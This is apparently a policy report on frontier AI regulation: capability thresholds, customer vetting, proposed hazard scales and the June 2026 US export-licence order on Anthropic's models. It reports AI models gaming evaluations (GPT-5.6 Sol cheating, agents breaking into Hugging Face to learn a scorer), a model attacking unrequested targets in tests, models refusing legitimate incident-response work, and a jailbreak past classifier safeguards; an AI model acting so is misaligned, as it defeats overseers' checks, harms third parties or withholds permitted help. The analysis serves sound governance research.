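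The first group of partners illustrates the problem of choosing who gets access. IAPS found that the group was mainly information-technology companies and apparently left out Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make control equipment for power grids and factories. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need access to the best tools.

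OpenAI gave more defenders access from the start, with safeguards that vary by user. Many security professionals also favour wider access. When the US government restricted two newer Anthropic models in June 2026, 76 security leaders signed an open letter asking it to lift the controls. Practitioners at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, agreed that the restrictions probably hurt defenders more than attackers, because sophisticated attackers had already built capable systems from older models. This is a good argument about skilled attackers, but it applies less to terrorists who lack the skill to build such systems.

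On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded its programme for verifying security professionals and divided it into three tiers of access, one of which includes the original Glasswing members. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and every tier includes the company's most capable models with fewer blocks on cybersecurity requests than usual. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed customer checks to keep terrorists from getting access, and such checks are now also used to give more defenders access.

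## How developers and governments define a dangerous capability

A company has to decide which models are dangerous enough to require customer vetting before it can decide which customers to vet. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written capability thresholds for this purpose and apply them to their own models. A law would need thresholds that people outside the company could apply, so that two independent testers would classify the same model the same way.

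### The thresholds developers use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic defines two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

| Level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
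| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Without human help, it can write working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | It can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | It can "significantly help" more capable groups, such as teams with expert support, to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19 |

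The words "many", "hardened" and "significantly" have no numbers attached, so testers could judge the same result differently. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a hardened system, but the flaw only lets an attacker crash a machine. One tester might count it towards Critical because that level covers flaws of every severity, while another might want to see the model take control of the machine and then do the same to a dozen other systems.

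The two companies also measure different things. OpenAI's cyber levels mostly describe what a model can do by itself, so a tester can connect it to a practice network and watch what it does. Anthropic's levels describe uplift, or how much a model helps someone, so test results also depend on who is using the model. Nobody can test CB-2 directly, because that would mean trying to build the weapon.

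### How OpenAI and Anthropic classified their newest models

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. In early August, it had said only that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It had taken a similar approach in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model met the definition.

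Choosing safeguards according to which dangerous capabilities a developer can rule out is sensible, but it would be awkward in a law. The result depends on how thoroughly the developer has tested its model and how much doubt it will tolerate. Two developers with identical models could assign them different levels, and the more cautious developer would face heavier restrictions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of simulated runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assignment. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. This is good evidence that Astra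 can carry out a complicated attack unaided, but the targets were simulated, and OpenAI's definition refers to real critical systems.

Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, at CB-1 but not CB-2. The company makes this judgement itself. For earlier models, its system cards (the reports that accompany a release) relied on written tests, experts who probed the model, and trials in which people planned an attack on paper.

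It is hard to tell where CB-2 begins. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet it judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Both can be true because CB-2 also requires that the resulting weapon could do far more damage than past catastrophes. But judging that means predicting the damage from a weapon nobody has made, and another tester could reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion from the same results. No American law required an outsider to confirm either company's classification.

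### How far the evidence is from the thresholds

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on whether AI helps novices in biology. In the study, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. About half could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet.

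Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on most individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. But the 95% interval for that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

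These models therefore fall below CB-1 only if a model is presumed safe until it is proven to give significant help. A larger trial would narrow the range, but researchers would need more than 600 participants, each with laboratory space and supervision for weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

Trials that test only written plans are cheaper than laboratory trials and can give a very different impression. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63%, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by people with only the internet. Such trials don't measure practical skill, and a lack of it stopped nearly everyone in the laboratory, with or without AI.

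Tests of a model working alone avoid the cost of recruiting people, but testers still have to decide what counts as success. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, meaning the length of task that it completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take. If *t* is that time, METR models the chance of success as

*P*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

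where *h* is the time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if as success, and 71 hours under an intermediate treatment. METR did not consider these figures robust, and regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimated that month, this difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

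A law restricting models with a horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week, would allow GPT-5.6 Sol under one scoring rule and restrict it under the other two. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants honest work, but it can hide the dangerous capabilities a security official is looking for. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents cheated by breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

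In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating models' abilities in cybersecurity or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A statute that named these capabilities without specifying a method would let whoever ran the tests choose one.

### Four ways to write the trigger

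A test score is the easiest trigger to administer because a regulator can run the same questions on every model before release, and anyone with the questions can repeat the test. But written tests mostly measure knowledge, which is Gupta and Reddie's objection to the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a widely used set of questions about hazardous subjects. A model can answer detailed questions about chemical ingredients without being able to design a workable way of combining them. A ban based on the virology scores that Hendrycks and colleagues cited would have covered some models in early 2025. A few months later, similar models gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory.

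Measured uplift is closer to what people worry about, but it takes much longer to establish. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then developers had replaced the models they had tested, and an adaptation buffer of four to seven months could have passed.

Uplift also depends on the baseline. If testers compare each new model with the tools people already have, including last year's models, every step may look small. Five generations that each multiply success by 1.3 together raise it 3.7-fold, yet none would reach a threshold set at a doubling. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biological thresholds by comparing each model with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline captures the total increase, but it can lead to restrictions on a model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

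A law can instead refer to real-world effects, as does a draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term danger that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

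These numbers don't specify how likely the harm must be. A model might have a 4% chance of enabling a $20 billion cyberattack within a year. The possible damage is far above the limit, but the expected damage, $800 million, is below it. Lawyers would argue about whether a 4% chance is enough, and testers would argue about whether the chance is really 4% or 0.4%. As Baker Botts points out, no incident that the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused damage on this scale, so there is little experience from which to estimate the odds.

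A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to a summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The definition also covers systems capable enough to dominate humans, including by overthrowing the US government.

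A lawyer writing on the forum LessWrong objects to defining a ban by the outcome it is meant to prevent. Developers need to know in advance whether a project is legal, and inspectors need to find a violation while there is still time to stop it. A ban on systems that can overthrow the government has failed if the only way to prove a violation is that the overthrow has happened. The lawyer argues that the law should prohibit something that can be checked earlier, such as a particular ability or a training method.

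Supporters of a ban could reply that people may recognise a danger before they know its technical signs. In 1939, physicists could warn that an atomic bomb was possible, but they could not have written the limits on enrichment equipment that inspectors use now. This is a fair argument for stating a statute's aim broadly, as long as a regulator can add specific limits later, but it does not help a prosecutor who has to show that a company violated the ban. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that penalties could include breaking up offending companies and imprisoning executives for decades. It adds that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities become unacceptable.

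Gupta and Reddie define AI weaponization as "the intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to harm bodies, computers or minds. The definition also covers giving one side an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, and materially helping with either, which means reducing the skill, time or resources needed. A crop-monitoring model would qualify if it could find military targets after changes that took little effort, but not if it needed substantial retraining first.

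The definition mentions intent to distinguish a terrorist from a toxicologist who asks the same question. But it joins intent and capability with "or", so a system that can write zero-day exploits counts as weaponized whatever its owner intends. Claude Mythos Preview would qualify even while defenders were using it to fix flaws. If the definition required both intent and capability, it would exclude the defenders' use, but it would also exclude a dangerous model until someone misused it. The 2013 Wassenaar definition of intrusion software had the same problem, and negotiators eventually wrote exemptions for particular users and purposes.

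Gupta and Reddie want to measure capability by testing models on complete tasks. A chemistry test would check whether a model can design a new toxic molecule or a workable way of making one, and testers would vary the tools and hardware available to it. A cybersecurity test would record how often the model produces a working exploit and how long it takes. The legal thresholds would change with the results. Gupta and Reddie concede that developers could train models to do well on the tests, and that a central testing body could become a bottleneck.

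The same model can meet some of the four triggers and not others. Suppose a model scores higher than expert virologists on a written test. In a trial of 150 novices, 8% succeed in the laboratory with its help and 6% without it. Nobody has used the model in an attack, and its developer sells it to drug companies.

| Trigger | Result for this model |
|---|---|
| A test score above the expert level | Restricted |
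| Proof that it at least doubles novices' success | Not restricted, although the trial was too small to exclude a doubling |
| A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Depends on a forecast |
| Harmful intent, or an immediate capability to assist harm | Restricted if testers judge the help to be material, despite the developer's good intentions |

A regulator could apply these triggers in sequence, using scores from a cheap test to decide which models need a slower trial. That would save money, but someone would still have to decide what to do with a model during the trial.

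### Who would set a common scale

The European Union has left much of the work of defining dangerous capabilities to developers. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) names four dangers that companies with the most capable models must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs the code defines its own tiers of risk for each danger. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company must usually also bring in outside evaluators. A regulator can check whether a company follows its own tiers, but one company's middle tier need not match another's.

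*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes a single scale of AI hazard levels for the United States. It is a policy outline with no legal force and lists no author, sponsor or bill number, though phrases such as "Whistleblowers are telling us" suggest that it came from a congressional office. Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels together and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check them against real incidents. Each level would have its own required safeguards, and federal examiners stationed inside the leading companies would test whether the safeguards matched the risk.

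The scale would follow two older ones. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into categories by whether an accident could seriously harm people beyond the site, across the site or only near the accident. Officials assign the category mainly from the amount of each radioactive material present. They divide the quantity of each material, *q*, by that material's threshold for the category, *T*, and the facility reaches the category if the ratios *q*/*T* add up to at least 1. Two inspectors who measure the materials accurately will therefore get the same answer. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for AI models, and training compute, the obvious candidate, does not track danger closely enough.

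The biosafety levels used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) are a better comparison. They run from 1 to 4, and experts choose a level based on how easily a microbe spreads, how severe the disease is, whether a treatment exists and what the laboratory plans to do. The same virus can require different levels for different work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, laboratories could run routine diagnostic tests on patient samples at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus. An AI scale could similarly place a model higher when its developer connects it to the internet or removes its filters. But microbiologists have decades of laboratory accidents and outbreaks to learn from, and a model, unlike a microbe, can gain new abilities from a better prompt. Six months is enough time to write such a scale for AI, though probably not to show that different examiners would apply it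 consistently.

Other American proposals differ mainly in who would do the testing. Senator Maria Cantwell wants NIST to write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and wants government and independent experts to test those systems continuously, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, a Commerce Department official would license private verifiers. The largest developers would have to hire one to judge whether their precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Like "significantly help", this phrase needs a definition, and a verifier paid by the developer has a reason to interpret it leniently.

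The American AI Security Act would give the job to the National Security Agency (NSA). MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would give the agency access to models before release. It would then have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether a model has serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the bill, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He has a good point about weapons, because officials cannot share secret designs with every evaluator. But outsiders could not check the agency's conclusions. Sixty days is also too short for a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, so reviewers would have to rely on test scores and expert judgement.

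In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposes making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's AI testing centre, the main federal body for frontier safety. Gupta and Reddie also want the centre to design the tests, but with the tests run on separate public computers, where developers could submit models without exposing the weights. They want independent researchers and civil society to help govern the process so that the largest companies don't define danger to suit themselves.

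Some senators would avoid a capability threshold. In September 2026, they discussed letting the commerce secretary require developers to prove that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Courts apply such standards in many other fields, but usually after an injury and with established industry practice as a guide.

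States and other countries are working on their own AI standards without waiting for Congress to act. In November, experts convened by California's governor recommended that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Australia plans mandatory rules for "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", as quoted in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). In Toner's terms, this is a frontier target. Under a literal reading, the rules would stop covering a model once better ones appeared, even if the older model could still help someone make a weapon. The Australian government has not yet set specific thresholds. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards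 committee, includes principles for grading AI risks.

AISI, the British institute that tested Astra, has a more modest aim. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards, and says it does not seek to impose requirements. It might be most useful to agree on shared methods first, because governments could then compare results even if they set different limits.

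No federal scale was close to becoming law in late 2026. Democrats had won control of the next Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump still resisted anything that might slow the industry. His June executive order had told agencies to design a voluntary testing framework. They finished it in August, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). ARI (2026), an advocacy group, claimed in August that the administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases on "unspecified criteria". If so, officials were already making the decisions that a hazard scale is supposed to guide, and developers had no published threshold to check their models against beforehand.

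## The June 2026 US licence order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to a running AI model for the first time. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and withdrew the requirement 18 days later. The department did not publish the order, but Reuters and Bloomberg saw copies.

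### From release to restored access

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block many requests about hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

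The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main instruction, that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

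In American export law, a foreign person is anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The order therefore applied both to a customer in Toronto and to a Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's offices. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

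On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's foreign staff use the model again. The list covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

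| Period | Customers with access to Mythos 5 | Customers with access to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12–26 June | None | None |
| 26–30 June | Listed American organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them | None |
| From 1 July | American organisations, with talks continuing about other partners | The public |

Lutnick attached conditions to the withdrawal. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

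### The legal basis

Before anyone outside had seen the June 12 letter, lawyers had to guess which law it relied on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* correctly suggested the Export Control Reform Act. But it pointed to the power to require licences for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, which the department had often used in letters to chip companies. Lutnick had in fact cited two other provisions, according to Mayer Brown:

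- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act** lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations** lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

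The danger Lutnick cited was therefore foreign military intelligence. He did not describe the facts behind this concern or explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, but Mayer Brown thinks it has some basis in what is publicly known about the models' hacking abilities.

The Harvard Law Review essay describes as odd Lutnick's use of a provision about particular countries to restrict people from every country. Officials could fairly defend the broad control by saying that a ban on Chinese users alone would be easy to evade, since a Chinese agency can work through a Canadian's account or a French reseller. But the order required no licence for American customers, so the agency could also work through an American front company.

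On 18 June 2026, four members of the U.S. House of Representatives from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had gone through the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2). They read the law as requiring this process before the department identifies something as an emerging technology subject to control.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave part of an answer at a House hearing in July. He testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve an is-informed letter. His testimony explains how the Commerce Department could act alone under section 744.22, but it does not answer the House members' question, which was whether the department could skip the process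 in section 4817.

### Why treating remote use as an export was new

Foreign customers of Fable 5 never receive the model's weights. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that what crosses the border is access to a capability "rather than possession of technology".

BIS's three advisory opinions, still on its website in June 2026, treat this kind of access as outside export law unless technology or source code is transferred. The 2025 rule on model weights did not cover use of a model either. But Lutnick's order was based on the premise that giving someone access to a model can itself be an export.

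One way to justify that assumption is to treat the model as "technology", which the law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Plans for a centrifuge are technology because a factory needs them to build one. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter does not identify any item that a person would need Mythos or Fable to develop, produce or use. Someone who types a question and reads the answer also does not seem to have received the model.

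The argument is stronger for the model's answers, because some of them may contain controlled information. A Lawfare article suggests that the government was trying to control outputs that would help an adversary carry out a cyberattack. The US control on know-how for intrusion software might cover some of those outputs.

But most customers don't ask for anything of that kind. According to the Lawfare article, the case for banning all foreign access therefore depends on whether Anthropic's filters work. If the filters reliably block the dangerous answers, ordinary foreign users receive nothing that export law controls, but if users can easily get past the filters, the government has a better case for restricting access to the whole model.

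No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. It dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the order may not be impartial.

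### What Amazon's researchers found

Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The classifiers block finding flaws in software, among other tasks, because both attackers and defenders do it.

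A *jailbreak* is a way of getting past such safeguards, and Anthropic distinguishes three degrees. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that was blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable by the end of June.

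Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic considers this a minor jailbreak. It reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also tested whether at least eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration, and all of them could. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave a foreign intelligence service only what it could already get from a Chinese model.

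Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was trying to get its product back on sale. They also show only that these particular flaws were easy to find. Fable is much more capable than Haiku, and an official could reasonably ask what the same technique would produce on a harder target. Anthropic replies that the technique did not expose any ability unique to Mythos. That may well be true, but the comparison with other models cannot prove it.

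Anthropic's account also became more detailed over time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), from the evening of the order, described a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Only the 30 June account mentions the code for exploiting one of them.

To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

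### The government's account of the decision

The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. At the July hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risk of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was a job for another part of the department and named CAISI.

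This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI thought highly even of the original safeguards. CAISI may have considered the safeguards unusually good while senior officials still found the remaining risk too high, or its researchers may have become more confident after two weeks of testing. Outsiders cannot tell, because neither CAISI's assessment nor the Amazon report is public.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. The administration claims that Anthropic did not respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios. Politico reported, according to Bove, that officials had asked the company to take Fable off the market voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Anthropic complained in its 12 June statement that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. These accounts could all be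 true, since a company might dismiss a verbal warning it considers trivial, and officials might take the dismissal as proof that only an order would work.

Relations between the US government and Anthropic were already hostile. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting the company. The earlier dispute makes that suspicion understandable but is not evidence of why Lutnick sent the letter.

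### Objections to the order

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard, arguing that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all releases. Reddie agrees that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak. The House members asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard.

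On 3 August 2026, five U.S. senators asked the administration how it would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and fixable weaknesses from capabilities that create unacceptable risk. Without an answer, a developer cannot know whether its next model will lead to a similar licence order, or how to avoid one.

The government also restricted OpenAI, though less formally. On 26 June, after talks with the administration, the company limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. This weakens the charge that officials cared only about Anthropic, but it strengthens the complaint about missing criteria, because no published criteria explain why Anthropic received a licence order backed by the threat of prosecution while OpenAI received a request.

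Nationality is a poor basis for deciding who may use an online service. An internet address suggests where users are but not what citizenship they hold, so relying on it would let in a French student in Ohio and block an American in Berlin. Anthropic would therefore have had to collect identity documents from a very large number of people, and companies that build Fable into their own products would have had to check their users too. Even then, the checks would mostly have kept out honest foreigners, because an intelligence service could use a stolen American identity.

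Why the order covered Mythos 5 is also unclear. The jailbreak mattered because it might give the public an ability that Fable's safeguards were supposed to block. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to get past, but only trusted partners could use it. Lutnick restored Mythos first, to a list of approved organisations, which suggests the department also saw vetting customers as adequate protection.

In the open letter, which eventually had more than 120 signatures, security professionals asked for an end to the controls and a new process for judging AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, worry that case-by-case decisions may discourage companies from disclosing dangers. Officials act on the dangers they happen to hear about, so a developer that finds a dangerous biological capability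 in its own model may hesitate to tell a government that could respond by shutting the model down.

### The case for acting by letter

The best defence of the order is that officials may have had to act within hours. Once someone posts a working jailbreak online, anyone can copy it. Writing a regulation takes months at least, and the American rule on intrusion software took eight years. The department cut off access the same evening by sending a letter. Access can be cut off this way only while the model stays on the developer's servers.

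The government also had no obvious alternative, because no law gave it a general power to pause the sale of a dangerous model and Anthropic had reportedly refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Just Security criticises the secrecy but concedes that, without broader safety rules, the department may have no option except private directives to single companies. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the legal case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

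The need for speed justifies restricting a model before the analysis is complete, but it does much less to justify keeping a worldwide ban on Fable in place for 18 days without publishing the reasons. The lack of another tool is a good reason to ask Congress to create one, but it does not give an agency new legal powers.

As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical characteristics concern it, it could publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list. Other developers could then check their models against a threshold, and BIS would not have to wait years for a permanent entry.

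### Allied countries and access that Washington can revoke

The 2025 rule had let companies from 18 partner countries hold controlled weights without a licence. The June order made no exception for allies, so a British hospital needed the same permission as a Chinese ministry. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

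The exemption of 26 June covered only a list of American organisations and left out those in allied countries, although Glasswing already included organisations in more than 15 countries. On 30 June, when Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve foreigners, it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government about restoring its international partners' access to Mythos 5. A foreign electricity company could therefore be waiting for the US government's approval even though no export control applied.

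Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without a leading AI developer have access to frontier models only as a privilege, which the producing country can withdraw within days, even from an ally. Few countries can afford to keep building their own models instead. By the figures they cite, the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a budget that pays for one today would cover between a quarter and a twelfth of the cost in two years. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems.

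Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper protections. Governments could negotiate guaranteed access, run models on computers they control, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool resources with neighbours. They should also train specialists and maintain basic security. Most successful break-ins still exploit simple failures such as unpatched software, so Woodward and Rogoyski do not claim that the June shutdown left allies defenceless. The danger from such a shutdown grows, however, as defenders come to rely on frontier models.

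A guarantee of access might be the hardest of these to obtain. An American government that thinks a model is dangerous will want to be able to withdraw it immediately, even from allies, whose users can be tricked or infiltrated like anyone else's. A more modest agreement could promise allies the same treatment as American organisations, including places on any list of trusted partners.

The five senators fear that customers will turn to Chinese models. They note that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown, which shows what investors expected but not that any customer switched. The senators also cite the July break-in at Hugging Face, which had to use a Chinese model in its investigation because American models refused to help with much of the work. Strict safeguards caused that problem, not export controls, but the two are connected because Anthropic got the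 controls lifted partly by making Fable refuse more requests.

### The June executive order and later rules

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on testing frontier models before release. It was a reduced version of a draft he was due to sign on 21 May, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). He reportedly dropped the draft hours before the signing because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

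The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

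The letter of 12 June still imposed a mandatory licence, though it did not strictly violate the executive order. Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves any power that the law already gives an agency. Lutnick relied on export law rather than section 3. Anthropic could fairly complain that the government had advertised a voluntary system and then used compulsion, but it would have struggled to win a lawsuit on that ground, partly because the executive order, by its own terms, creates no rights enforceable in court.

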